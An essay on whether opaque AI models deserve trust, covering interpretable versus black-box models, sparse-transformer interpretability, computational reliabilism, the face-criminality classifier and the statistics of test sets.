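Simple models might do well on tabular data for a more general reason. Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A statistician choosing five of 30 variables for a formula has about 140,000 combinations, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

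The Rashomon set consists of all the models whose error is within some small margin of the best model's. The bank's two networks, one relying on income and the other on postcode, would both belong to it.

Breiman saw the effect as a reason to distrust simple models as descriptions of nature. If dozens of formulas fit equally well and each makes different variables important, a statistician can't claim that hers is the true one. Rudin uses the same fact to defend simple models as predictors, and calls it a key tool in proving that the dilemma fails. Someone who only wants good predictions can use any simple model in the Rashomon set, even if it isn't the true one, and a larger set is more likely to contain a simple model.

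Here is a rough version of the argument with invented numbers. Suppose there are 50,000 rule lists short enough for a person to follow, and one in every 10,000 models of any kind is within a percentage point of the best. If the short lists are as likely as other models to be that good, about five of them will be, and the chance that at least one is will be over 99%. If only one model in ten million is that good, that chance drops to about 0.5%.

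The weak point is the assumption that short lists are as likely as other models to be accurate. Short lists aren't a random sample of models, so a large Rashomon set makes a good simple model likely only if simplicity doesn't itself rule out accuracy. The assumption seems reasonable for many tabular datasets. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again, for example, depends on much that no database contains. Once a model has captured the predictable part, more detail can't improve it, so many models reach about the same accuracy, and some of them can be simple. Breiman's diabetes data may be another example, since both of his methods got about a quarter of the cases wrong.

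A single pixel, by contrast, carries almost no information about which digit a picture shows, and shifting the digit slightly can change a large share of the pixel values without changing the right answer. Short rules about individual pixels therefore all fail for much the same reason. The Rashomon set could contain billions of networks but no rule list that a person could follow.

### Images

Breiman gives results for several methods on the same handwritten ZIP code digits. The single tree misread 17.1% of them, the forest 6.2%, and a neural network designed for the task 5.1%. A support vector machine, which separates the digits using an enormous number of pixel combinations, misread 4.1%. A person could not follow any of the three more accurate methods from start to finish.

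Rudin does not dispute this. She writes that deep learning has "major performance gains" in computer vision, and claims only that developers can build "some forms of interpretability" into an image model without losing accuracy. For example, a network might classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of earlier pictures, and show the user which ones it used. That could be very useful to a radiologist, but the user still wouldn't know how the network decides that two parts are similar, so most of the calculation would remain opaque. Her defense of simple models on tabular data is much stronger, and people who quote her against the trade-off in general tend to fail to distinguish the two arguments.

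### Language

The best measurement of how much performance language models lose when they are made easier to read comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models that were much easier to read than ordinary ones, and compared the two kinds.

A transformer is the type of network behind current language models. In an ordinary transformer, almost all the weights are nonzero, so each unit influences many others, and tracing any one influence is impractical. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

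To measure readability, they wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one task, it must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task to a set standard with everything else frozen at its average value. A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights that connect its units, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these sizes across the tasks.

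When a sparse and an ordinary model were equally good at predicting the next token, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The circuit for closing quotations has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that information to where the quotation has to close. The model still did the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, but did very badly when they removed the circuit itself.

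Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Two models can predict equally well even though one is much easier to read, so their ability doesn't depend on opacity. Sparse and ordinary models also predict much the same tokens poorly. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller and predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but the researchers couldn't keep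 the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Better engineering could remove some of this inefficiency, but probably not most of it. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and a matrix of scattered nonzero weights wastes that ability. On Nvidia's H100, the part built for block multiplication performs about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to ever match the efficiency of ordinary ones, and they consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way.

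The figure of 16 probably also overstates how understandable the sparse models are. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They admit that a small circuit can still be hard to understand, and some units in the sparse models do several jobs at once. More encouragingly, a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

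Nobody has done this for a model anywhere near as capable as the ones people use. Gao and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, making a model readable would take more computation the more capable it was, and beyond some point no amount of computation would be enough.

### What a buyer can infer from opacity

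A bank buying a loan model has tabular data, so it has little reason to expect an opaque model to beat a well-made table of points. The opaque model may be better, but the vendor should have to show this. Rudin suggests requiring any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. That seems like a good rule even if she is too optimistic, because the report would show the size of any real trade-off. She also considers a stricter rule, which would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

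For images and language the inference is different. Someone choosing between two translation programs, knowing only that one is simple enough to follow completely, should pick the other. But she will almost never face that choice, because every serious candidate is opaque. If 99% of good translation programs and 99% of bad ones are opaque, the Bayes factor of opacity is 1, and she learns nothing about a program's quality from the fact that it is opaque. A model can also be more accurate than any simple model and still be unreliable. Breiman's forest was far better than his tree at reading digits, but it still misread about one in 16, which is far too many for a machine that sorts mail.

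The accuracy advantage is therefore real for some tasks, but it belongs to large, expensive, unrestricted models and gives very little support to any particular opaque system. Some buyers demand more of systems they can't follow, and their choices may strengthen the correlation between opacity and performance among systems in use. Neither the accuracy advantage nor this selection explains why the man in Yudkowsky's story thought that not knowing how networks work was part of what made them wonderful.

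### The guru effect

The anthropologist Dan Sperber described a similar reaction to difficult writing. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), he argued that readers often judge a text to be profound because they have failed to understand it. They trust a famous thinker to have something worthwhile to say, so when they can't make sense of a passage, they conclude that the thought is too deep for them rather than that the author is confused. Readers also take one another's admiration as evidence and then add their own, so an author's reputation can grow far beyond what anybody's understanding of the work would justify.

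The guru effect is partly reasonable. A student who can't follow a proof by a good mathematician should usually blame herself, because other people have checked that mathematician's work. But she shouldn't count the difficulty as extra evidence that the proof is good, since muddled proofs are hard to follow too. People who admire a neural network are often in a better position than readers of an obscure philosopher, because they can check its answers. The effect is probably strongest when they can't, as when someone asks a chatbot about a subject she knows nothing about.

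### Who wants to use AI?

Sperber's essay is an argument about authors, not an experiment. The closest experimental evidence on AI comes from marketing research. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, measured how much people knew about AI and how willing they were to use it. In four polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents expected people who knew more about AI to be more willing to use it, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

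The researchers found the opposite. They first compared 27 countries, using an index of AI skills and jobs and a survey of attitudes to AI products. Each doubling of a country's skills score went with a drop of about six percentage points in favorable answers. The drop was still almost four points after adjusting for human development, but an index of how many specialists a country has is a poor measure of what its ordinary citizens know. The studies of individuals are more informative. In five of them, participants took a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions about AI:

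| Participants | Measure of willingness | Change per extra correct answer | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 US undergraduates | Using AI for written assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | 5% |
| 401 online workers | Past use of AI tools (1–5) | −0.09 | 8% |
| 1,006 people, representative of the US | Preferring AI to a human for 5 tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | General attitude to AI products (1–7) | −0.04 | 0.5% |
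| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | 4% |

The last column is calculated from the test statistics that Tully and colleagues report. The effects are in a consistent direction, but they are small to moderate. In the representative sample, a person who scored one standard deviation lower on the test (about 4.6 questions) was roughly half a point more favorable to AI on the seven-point scale. Among the 1,000 online participants, the difference was less than a tenth of a point. In the undergraduate study, 42% of the students failed a simple check that they were reading the questions, although excluding them didn't change whether the result was significant.

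Tully and colleagues think the reason is that AI seems magical to people who know little about it. They asked the representative sample whether they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and those with lower test scores agreed more. Seeing AI as magical accounted for between a tenth and a third of the link between knowledge and willingness. In the study of 1,000 online participants, the indirect effect through seeing AI as magical and then feeling awe was about as large as the whole link, but that link was tiny. These findings are correlational, since nobody taught the participants about AI to see whether they became less keen on it. Tully and colleagues acknowledge that such an experiment is needed.

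One result complicates the comparison with Sperber's gurus. The 1,000 online participants also rated how capable AI was of tasks such as driving a car or composing a song. Those who knew less about AI rated it as less capable and were more afraid of it, yet they were more willing to use it. So finding AI mysterious did not lead them to overrate its abilities. If mystery attracts people, it may do so without changing what they believe about accuracy, in which case their enthusiasm isn't a judgment about reliability at all.

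The effect also depends on the task. In a final study of 1,006 members of a consumer panel, half considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, and half considered tasks such as checking facts, which don't seem magical when AI does them. Each extra correct answer about AI lowered the preference for using AI by 0.12 points for the first kind of task and raised it by 0.08 points for the second.

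### People who avoid algorithms

Tully and colleagues themselves note that decades of studies have also found "algorithm aversion", a general preference for human decision makers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people mistakenly avoid algorithms after seeing them make an error. Tomaino and colleagues found in 2022 that consumers refused a service by an algorithm were less dissatisfied if they received an explanation of what the algorithm was for. In that study, not knowing what the algorithm was for seems to have made people like it less.

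These findings can all be true together. Algorithm aversion is about whether people on average prefer a human, whereas Tully and colleagues compared people who know more about AI with people who know less. A person who knows little about AI may still prefer the human, only less strongly than someone who knows more. Explaining one refusal is also different from teaching someone how AI works, and a rejected customer has more reason to be suspicious than a student who has just watched a chatbot write an essay. Still, the evidence is mixed, and anyone who claims that people are drawn to what they don't understand, or that they fear it, is relying on only part of it.

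Sellers can benefit from keeping a system mysterious. Rudin points out that a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but not for three rules that anyone can copy. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit from promoting "an aura of magic" to customers who know little about AI, though they add that this does not justify exploiting those customers. Both strategies work just as well for a bad product as for a good one, so a buyer impressed by the mystery should ask to see the test results.

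## Trusting a system on its track record

Computational reliabilists say that a buyer who has seen good test results doesn't also need to know how the system works. They argue that people can establish that an algorithm is reliable without following its calculations.

### Goldman's espresso machine

Computational reliabilism is a version of process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979. On Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who remembers eating toast this morning is justified in believing that she did, even if she doesn't know how memory works, because memory is reliable about recent meals.

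In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. They apply the same idea to computer simulations, arguing that a belief based on a simulation's results is justified if the simulation is reliable. No one can check every step of a large simulation, but mathematicians also prove things about all whole numbers without checking each one, using methods they have reason to trust.

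Pure process reliabilism is not much use to a buyer. If two banks have check readers with identical test results but one reader is unreliable, only the other bank's beliefs are justified, and neither bank can tell whether its own reader is the reliable one. Durán and Formanek therefore add a requirement that Goldman's theory lacks. A researcher who relies on a procedure to show that a simulation is reliable must be able to give reasons for trusting that procedure. For example, a simulation of how neighborhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of households, and its results are worthless if the random-number generator is faulty. Each method used as support then needs support itself, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain ends.

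Durán and Formanek treat a track record, meaning the history of successful and failed uses of similar methods, as only one of four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The second is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world. The third is robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models give the same result. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

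### From simulations to machine learning

Some of this evidence is harder to get for a neural network. The people who write a simulation start from equations, so they can check whether the program solves them correctly. Nobody has equations for what makes a scribble a 7, so a digit reader can't be checked in this way. Grote, Genin and Sullivan add in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that deep learning lacks the theory that would provide formal guarantees. Robustness analysis, which tests whether different models agree, is also weaker for neural networks. Durán and Formanek give the example of comparing two epidemic models that were built quite differently, one of which represented the Italian population person by person. Agreement between such different models is some evidence that their results are right, but ten networks trained on the same loan records might agree only because they all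 rely on postcode.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) nevertheless apply the view to medicine, while granting that some of the indicators need adjusting. Their example is an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because dose-AI is reliable and most of its results have been right.

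They also argue that transparency can't justify trust in a system. If a second program explains what dose-AI is doing, people need a reason to believe the explanation, and the second program may be just as opaque as the first. This is a fair worry about post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a short rule list, which needs no second program. Their own view has a similar problem, since the methods that establish reliability also need support. They later accept transparency as a further indicator of reliability, and even call it necessary though not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency. They would do better to call transparency useful but optional.

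Durán and Jongsma don't think a trustworthy result settles what a doctor should do. Two doctors can accept a reliable algorithm's finding that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis and still act differently. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

Durán (2025) gives the fullest version of the view in *Beyond transparency*, which covers algorithms used in science generally. He sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and picked out baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19.

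| Type of indicator | What it includes | BenevolentAI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, careful handling of data, tests on unfamiliar data | It used a search method that had worked well on similar problems |
| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge, use of accepted theories and concepts | It drew on established knowledge about genes, diseases and how drugs act |
| Social assessment | Debate, replication, further experiments | Other researchers warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and its proponents largely agreed |

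The indicators can also count against a system. Durán mentions Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses. Its makers hadn't tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. Someone could have noticed these problems without tracing the software's calculations.

Durán says that good technical performance is necessary for reliability but not sufficient. By reliability he means how a system would do over an appropriate range of cases if they arose. This definition is sensible, but the buyer still has to decide how much weight each indicator of reliability should have and what to do when indicators conflict. Durán acknowledges that he doesn't answer either question.

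Defenders of black boxes often point out that people already trust many things they don't understand, such as medicines, scientific instruments and human experts. In each case, though, people have more evidence than a list of past successes.

### Medicines

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane worked out the main mechanism in 1971. The bioethicist Alex John London used examples like this in 2019 to argue that doctors can reasonably rely on accurate medical AI that nobody can explain. The history shows that a treatment can be acceptable before anybody knows its mechanism, although mechanistic evidence can still help.

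Doctors trust modern medicines largely because of randomized trials, not just because patients who took them got better. These trials assign patients at random to receive the drug or not, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. Most test scores for AI measure how often a system's answers match the known ones, rather than whether patients do better when their doctors use the system, which a trial would measure. Grote and colleagues say such trials would be ideal but warn that trials of machine learning raise methodological problems that drug trials don't.

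A drug also stays the same after its trial, but a developer may retrain a diagnostic system every few months, so that a trial of last year's version tested a different product. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that just changing the order of the training examples can produce a substantially different model. If two hospitals update their copies of a system separately, the copies may give different diagnoses for identical patients.

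A drug's track record also usually carries over to new places better than an AI system's does. Aspirin relieves pain in Seoul for the same reason as in New York, whereas an AI system may depend on local records and habits. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. These results show why a hospital shouldn't assume that a record from elsewhere applies to its own patients. They don't cleanly measure a drop in reliability, though, because local doctors can be wrong and reporters have questioned how well Watson did in the United States.

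The comparison with medicines therefore supports trusting an opaque system that has done well in a randomized trial, as long as the hospital uses the same version under similar conditions. Very few systems meet that standard, and a high test score is not a substitute for it.

### Instruments

Durán compares algorithms to microscopes, and Durán and Jongsma mention that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them. These examples are weaker than they look, because the people who design microscopes and scanners know a great deal about optics and magnetism, and doctors can rely on that knowledge. There may be nobody with comparable knowledge of how a neural network works.

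Duede (2022) gives a better example in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*. Seventeenth-century optics couldn't explain why lenses magnified things, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes, and astronomers were justified in relying on them. Alchemists likewise used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH.

Duede thinks trust in these instruments was justified because a physical process connected each instrument to the thing it measured. Mercury expands in the same way whenever it gets warmer, so people can rely on a thermometer under the conditions in which they have established that it works. Simulations have no such physical connection to the climate or the galaxy they represent, but scientists can examine the equations and the methods for solving them. Duede argues that a deep network has neither kind of support. Its output comes from a learned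 mathematical function, and nobody knows what principles that function embodies or when they apply.

A network also has a physical connection to the world, since a camera records light from a check and the pixels determine the output. But we lack a reason to expect that the network will treat untested inputs like tested ones. A thermometer that is correct at 10, 20 and 30 degrees will almost certainly be correct at 25, because mercury doesn't suddenly behave differently in between. Similarly, a seventeenth-century astronomer could point his telescope at a distant tower, then walk over to see whether it had shown the tower correctly. When he later pointed it at Jupiter, the same lenses bent light in the same way. A network that reads three versions of a check correctly, however, may fail on a fourth that looks to a person as if it falls between them.

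Duede also denies that a record of success is enough by itself. Networks that do equally well in tests can behave very differently in use, as the bank's two loan models would. He adds that unusual cases may be common collectively even if each is rare, so a large test set can still miss many of them. He still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but he thinks the justification differs from the familiar one for relying on instruments or experts. He expects experiments on trained networks to provide part of it.

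Duede's argument would be less convincing against Durán than against someone who relied only on test scores. Duede considers a good track record, the kind of support that instruments have and the kind that experts have, and concludes that none of them justifies trust in a network. Durán wants to combine several kinds of partial evidence, which can be strong together even if none is enough alone. Someone still has to show that the combined evidence is strong in a given case.

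### Human experts

Nobody can trace how a radiologist's brain turns an image into a diagnosis, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine. Durán and Jongsma cite a 2019 argument of this kind by Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumption that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision makers and deny that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes right, because some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

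The comparison is correct about brains, but people don't trust experts by inspecting their brains. Duede says scientists rely on an expert because they believe she has good reasons for her claims and that others can evaluate those reasons. He imagines a mathematician who tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but he knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed her work. Her reputation gives him reason to trust her only because the proof exists and somebody has checked it.

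Hatherley describes other differences between doctors and machine learning systems. A doctor who gives different advice to two similar patients can explain why, and a small change in what she has learned is less likely to change her judgment drastically. Her judgment also affects far fewer people than a system that may influence millions of decisions.

Zerilli and colleagues could respond that experts' explanations are often inaccurate, since people don't always know what led them to a decision. That is true, but an explanation can be useful even if it misdescribes how the expert reached the decision. If a radiologist points to a shadow on the image, a colleague can look at the shadow and decide whether it is a tumor. It doesn't matter much whether the radiologist first noticed the shadow or something else.

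By that standard, some AI systems now have part of what experts have. Hatherley contrasts experts with systems that can't answer questions, but a chatbot can. A person can check any argument it gives, even though the argument may not describe how the model reached its conclusion. An image classifier that outputs only "malignant, 0.93" gives no argument to check. People also know from long experience how doctors tend to make mistakes, such as when they are tired or rushed, but have much less experience of how any particular network fails.

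### A classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán tests his view on a system with an apparently excellent record. In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) used 1,856 photographs to train and test four classifiers meant to tell criminals from other people by their faces. The best was a neural network, which Durán says scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC. He takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly.

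AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well a system ranks cases. An AUC of 0.954 means that the network gives a randomly chosen criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen person with no convictions 95.4% of the time. It is a mistake to read this as the share of photographs labeled correctly, which also depends on how high a score has to be before the network labels someone a criminal. Even a network with a perfect AUC of 1 would be right only about 60% of the time if the cutoff were so high that it labeled everyone innocent, because only about 60% of the people (about 1,120) had no convictions.

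Wu and Zhang reported an accuracy of 89.51%. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020), a critique of this line of research, quotes this figure from their paper. Synced's *automated inference on criminality using face images* (2017), a summary for general readers, gives the same figure and notes that the paper lists the AUC results separately. The network's error rate was therefore about 10%, twice what Durán's reading implies.

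Even with 89.51% accuracy, the network could be wrong about most of the people it flagged outside the sample. In a city of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have criminal convictions, it would correctly flag about 895 of those with convictions, assuming it is equally accurate for both groups. But it would also flag about 10,385 people without convictions, so only 8% of the people it flagged would have one.

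This is awkward for Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. The network would count as reliable because it would classify 89.51% of the city correctly, yet a police officer who trusted its "criminal" labels would nearly always be wrong. Philosophers have long raised a related objection to Goldman, called the generality problem: the same belief can be attributed to many processes, depending on how broadly one describes them, and some are more reliable than others. A computational reliabilist should therefore specify the kind of output, the task and the conditions for which she calls a system reliable.

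Durán himself rejects the classifier for a different reason. He points out that who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and that Wu and Zhang's network has no connection to what researchers know about crime. He calls this kind of work "just a bunch of data analysis". In his terms, the classifier does well on some technical indicators but fails on scientific practice.

So a reliabilist can reject the classifier without looking inside it. But Durán also says that Wu and Zhang's beliefs would be unjustified however accurate the network was, which is hard for a reliabilist to defend. If the network kept identifying criminals correctly from new photographs in new cities, and nearly everyone it flagged was a criminal, then believing it would be justified on Durán's own definition, no matter how little criminology it contained.

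His argument would be stronger if he treated the missing connection as evidence that the accuracy isn't real. Suppose a researcher initially thinks it 100 times more likely that the two sets of photographs differ in some irrelevant way, such as the camera or the clothing, than that faces reveal criminality this well. Both hypotheses predict a high test score, so the score has a Bayes factor of about 1 between them, and the irrelevant difference remains about 100 times more likely. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* similarly attributes the published results to poorly designed experiments in which extraneous factors correlated with the labels.

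Wu and Zhang did try to rule out some errors. Durán reports that they addressed lighting, angle and clothing, and that they retrained the network after assigning the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. This is good evidence that the original result wasn't due to chance or memorization. But random labels would break the link between the labels and the cameras as well as the link between the labels and the faces, so the test can't show which one the network had used. A better test, which also wouldn't require looking inside the network, would use new photographs of both groups, taken by the same people with the same equipment.

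Durán also uses the case to argue, unconvincingly, that transparency doesn't help. He treats Wu and Zhang's appeal to their AUC as an appeal to the network's inner functions, but anyone can calculate an AUC from scores and correct labels without knowing anything about the network. Wu and Zhang relied on a track record, and it misled them. In a footnote, Durán allows that a supporter of explanation methods could argue that such a method might have identified what the network was ignoring.

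### Who judges the indicators?

Grote and colleagues object that computational reliabilism may presuppose what it is supposed to provide. Two of the original four sources of evidence, the history of implementations and expert knowledge, depend on the field already having sound standards for using these systems. But machine learning often disrupts a field's standards. For example, judges disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending. If experts don't yet know how to evaluate a system, their approval isn't good evidence that it is reliable.

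A community can also agree and be wrong. In the late nineteenth century, the Italian physician Cesare Lombroso taught that many criminals were born that way and could be recognized partly by their faces, and he had a large following. If Wu and Zhang had presented their classifier to his followers, it would have fit accepted theory and been well received, so Durán's second and third types of indicator would have supported it.

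Durán's 2025 chapter doesn't answer Grote and colleagues directly, but it suggests how he might. He describes all claims of reliability as provisional, accepts that communities may lose confidence in old indicators as new ones appear, and says that fallible people can't expect much more than their best efforts. This is a reasonable description of science, but it doesn't help a court that has to decide this year whether to use a risk score.

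The objection matters much less when everyone agrees on what a correct answer is. A bank can find out what amount a customer meant to write on a check, so it doesn't need a mature science of check reading to tell whether its network works. The objection matters most when people disagree about what the system should predict, or can't find out whether it was right. People most need guidance in these cases, but computational reliabilism gives the least guidance here because test records are hardest to interpret.

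### When the doctor and the system disagree

Hatherley raises a more practical problem. A specialist may examine a patient and recommend one treatment while an opaque system recommends another. Hatherley interprets computational reliabilism as implying that the doctor should defer to whichever is more reliable, but he argues that it's often unclear which one that is. The system may do better across the whole population but worse at this hospital or for patients with this disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the others.

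Knowing which is more reliable overall may not help much anyway. Take a yes-or-no diagnosis that the doctor gets right 90% of the time and the system 92% of the time, and assume that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

- The system is right and the doctor is wrong in 0.92 × 0.10 = 9.2% of cases.
- The doctor is right and the system is wrong in 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2% of cases.

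So when they disagree, the system is right only 56% of the time (9.2 ÷ 16.4). The doctor should lean slightly toward the system if she knows nothing else, but any good evidence about this patient could outweigh that. If she disagreed with another doctor, they could compare their reasons and might find that one of them had overlooked a test result, but with an opaque classifier she has only its answer and its record.

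Durán and Jongsma, writing before Hatherley, say that doctors should not follow even a reliable system blindly, and that experts should deliberate about its recommendations and discuss them with the patient. This avoids the crude rule of deferring to the more reliable party, but it doesn't explain how a doctor should weigh an answer that comes without reasons. No theory of justification makes it easy to choose between two reliable sources that contradict each other, and the choice is harder here because one of the sources can't be questioned.

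### Outputs that people can check

Some answers can be checked without trusting the system that produced them. If a program factors 8,051 as 83 times 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the two numbers. That check works even if the program is opaque and wrong about most other numbers.

Philosophers of science distinguish between discovery, which is how someone comes up with an idea, and justification, which is what supports it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing in front of a fire. Chemists accepted the structure because of the evidence for it, so it didn't matter whether the way he thought of it was reliable. Duede applies this distinction to deep learning. He argues that opacity doesn't matter if scientists can verify the output independently, but that it becomes a problem when they treat the output as a claim that only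 the process behind it could justify.

In Durán's example, BenevolentAI's system proposed baricitinib, other scientists debated the proposal, and further laboratory testing supported it. Once researchers have tested a drug properly, the tests are their reason for believing that it works. Baricitinib's success is some evidence that BenevolentAI is a good source of ideas, but doctors who prescribe the drug aren't relying on the algorithm.

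Reliability still affects how much checking it takes to find a right answer. A system that is right once in 200 attempts would be very useful for finding the factors of large numbers, since a computer can check each answer almost instantly. It would be close to useless for proposing drugs if checking them meant running 200 clinical trials.

Independent checking works especially well in mathematics. Suppose a company publishes several hundred manuscripts by an AI model, and many of them include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician can accept a result proved in Lean without trusting the model, as long as she trusts Lean's checking program and makes sure that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

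The manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors that nobody has found. The many proofs that passed are only weak evidence that the rest are correct, because the two groups may differ. Some results may have no Lean proof because their subject is hard to formalize, which would tell us little about whether they are correct. Others may have none because the argument contains a gap, which would have stopped any attempt to formalize it. Until someone knows why these manuscripts lack Lean proofs, mathematicians will have to read them.

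Checking can also miss one kind of error entirely. If a system flags suspicious moles, doctors can biopsy each one and find the false alarms, but they have no reason to cut out the moles it called harmless. A hospital could therefore check every mole the system flags and still not know how many cancers it misses.

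## What a test record leaves unproved

A hospital can find out how many cancers a mole classifier misses by running it on moles that doctors have already biopsied, including those that turned out to be harmless. These moles are a test set, meaning cases with known answers that weren't used to train the system. The hospital can learn a lot from a good test set even if nobody understands the system, and statisticians can calculate how much.

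### What a fresh test set proves

Suppose a system would give the right answer in a share p of all the cases it will meet. A tester picks n of these cases at random and finds that the system gets a share p̂ of them right. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often the two shares can be far apart:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here ε is the size of the gap between measured and true accuracy. For 95% confidence, the tester sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for ε, which gives √(ln 40 ÷ (2n)). With 10,000 cases this is √(3.69 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.014. Measured accuracy will therefore be within about 1.4 percentage points of true accuracy in at least 95% of such tests. With 1,000 cases the margin is 4.3 points.

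Hoeffding's bound has no term for what is inside the system, so it holds equally for three if-then rules, a network with a billion weights and a person tossing a coin. This is the best argument for judging systems by their outputs alone. The bound is also cautious, because if a system is about 90% accurate, the usual approximation gives a smaller margin of 0.6 points with 10,000 cases.

The 95% describes how often the method works, not how good any particular test was. Grote and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies only before the tester draws the cases. She may then draw an unrepresentative set and be unable to tell from the score.

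The bound also assumes that the test cases are drawn independently from the conditions of use. Biopsied moles violate this assumption, because doctors biopsy the ones that look suspicious. A classifier's accuracy on them may differ a lot from its accuracy on everyone who walks into a clinic.

Finally, nobody may use the test set to choose the system. Grote and colleagues mention that a deep network trained on pure noise will fit the noise closely and then fail on new samples, so accuracy on the training data proves very little. A developer who keeps reusing a test set runs into a milder form of the same problem. Suppose she tries 1,000 versions of a model on the same 300 cases, and each version is really 90% accurate, with errors independent of the others'. The top version will score about 95% by chance, and if she reports only that score, she will overstate its accuracy to her customers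 by about five points.

A statistician can correct for this if the developer fixed all the versions in advance and says how many there were. With 10,000 cases, allowing for 1,000 versions widens the margin only from 1.4 to 2.3 points. There is no such simple correction if she looked at each score before designing the next version. Grote and colleagues therefore say that a developer can use a test set only once. She then has to decide how much data to hold back, since she can't train on the cases she saves for testing.

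### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Buyers often hear that a system hasn't failed once. If its failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

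The bank's check reader got all 300 checks right, so the bank can be 95% confident that it misreads no more than 1%. This is much weaker than the near-certainty the bank reached earlier, when it was choosing between a network that misreads 0.1% of checks and one that misreads 5%, because a real network could have any failure rate. One that misreads 0.5% of checks has a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests, so the bank has ruled out the 5% network but can't tell 0.1% from 0.5%. To be equally confident that the rate is at most 0.1%, it would need 3,000 tests without an error. With one error, it would need about 4,700 tests in total.

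| Test cases | Hoeffding margin for accuracy | Upper bound on failure rate if there are no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.8 points | 1% |
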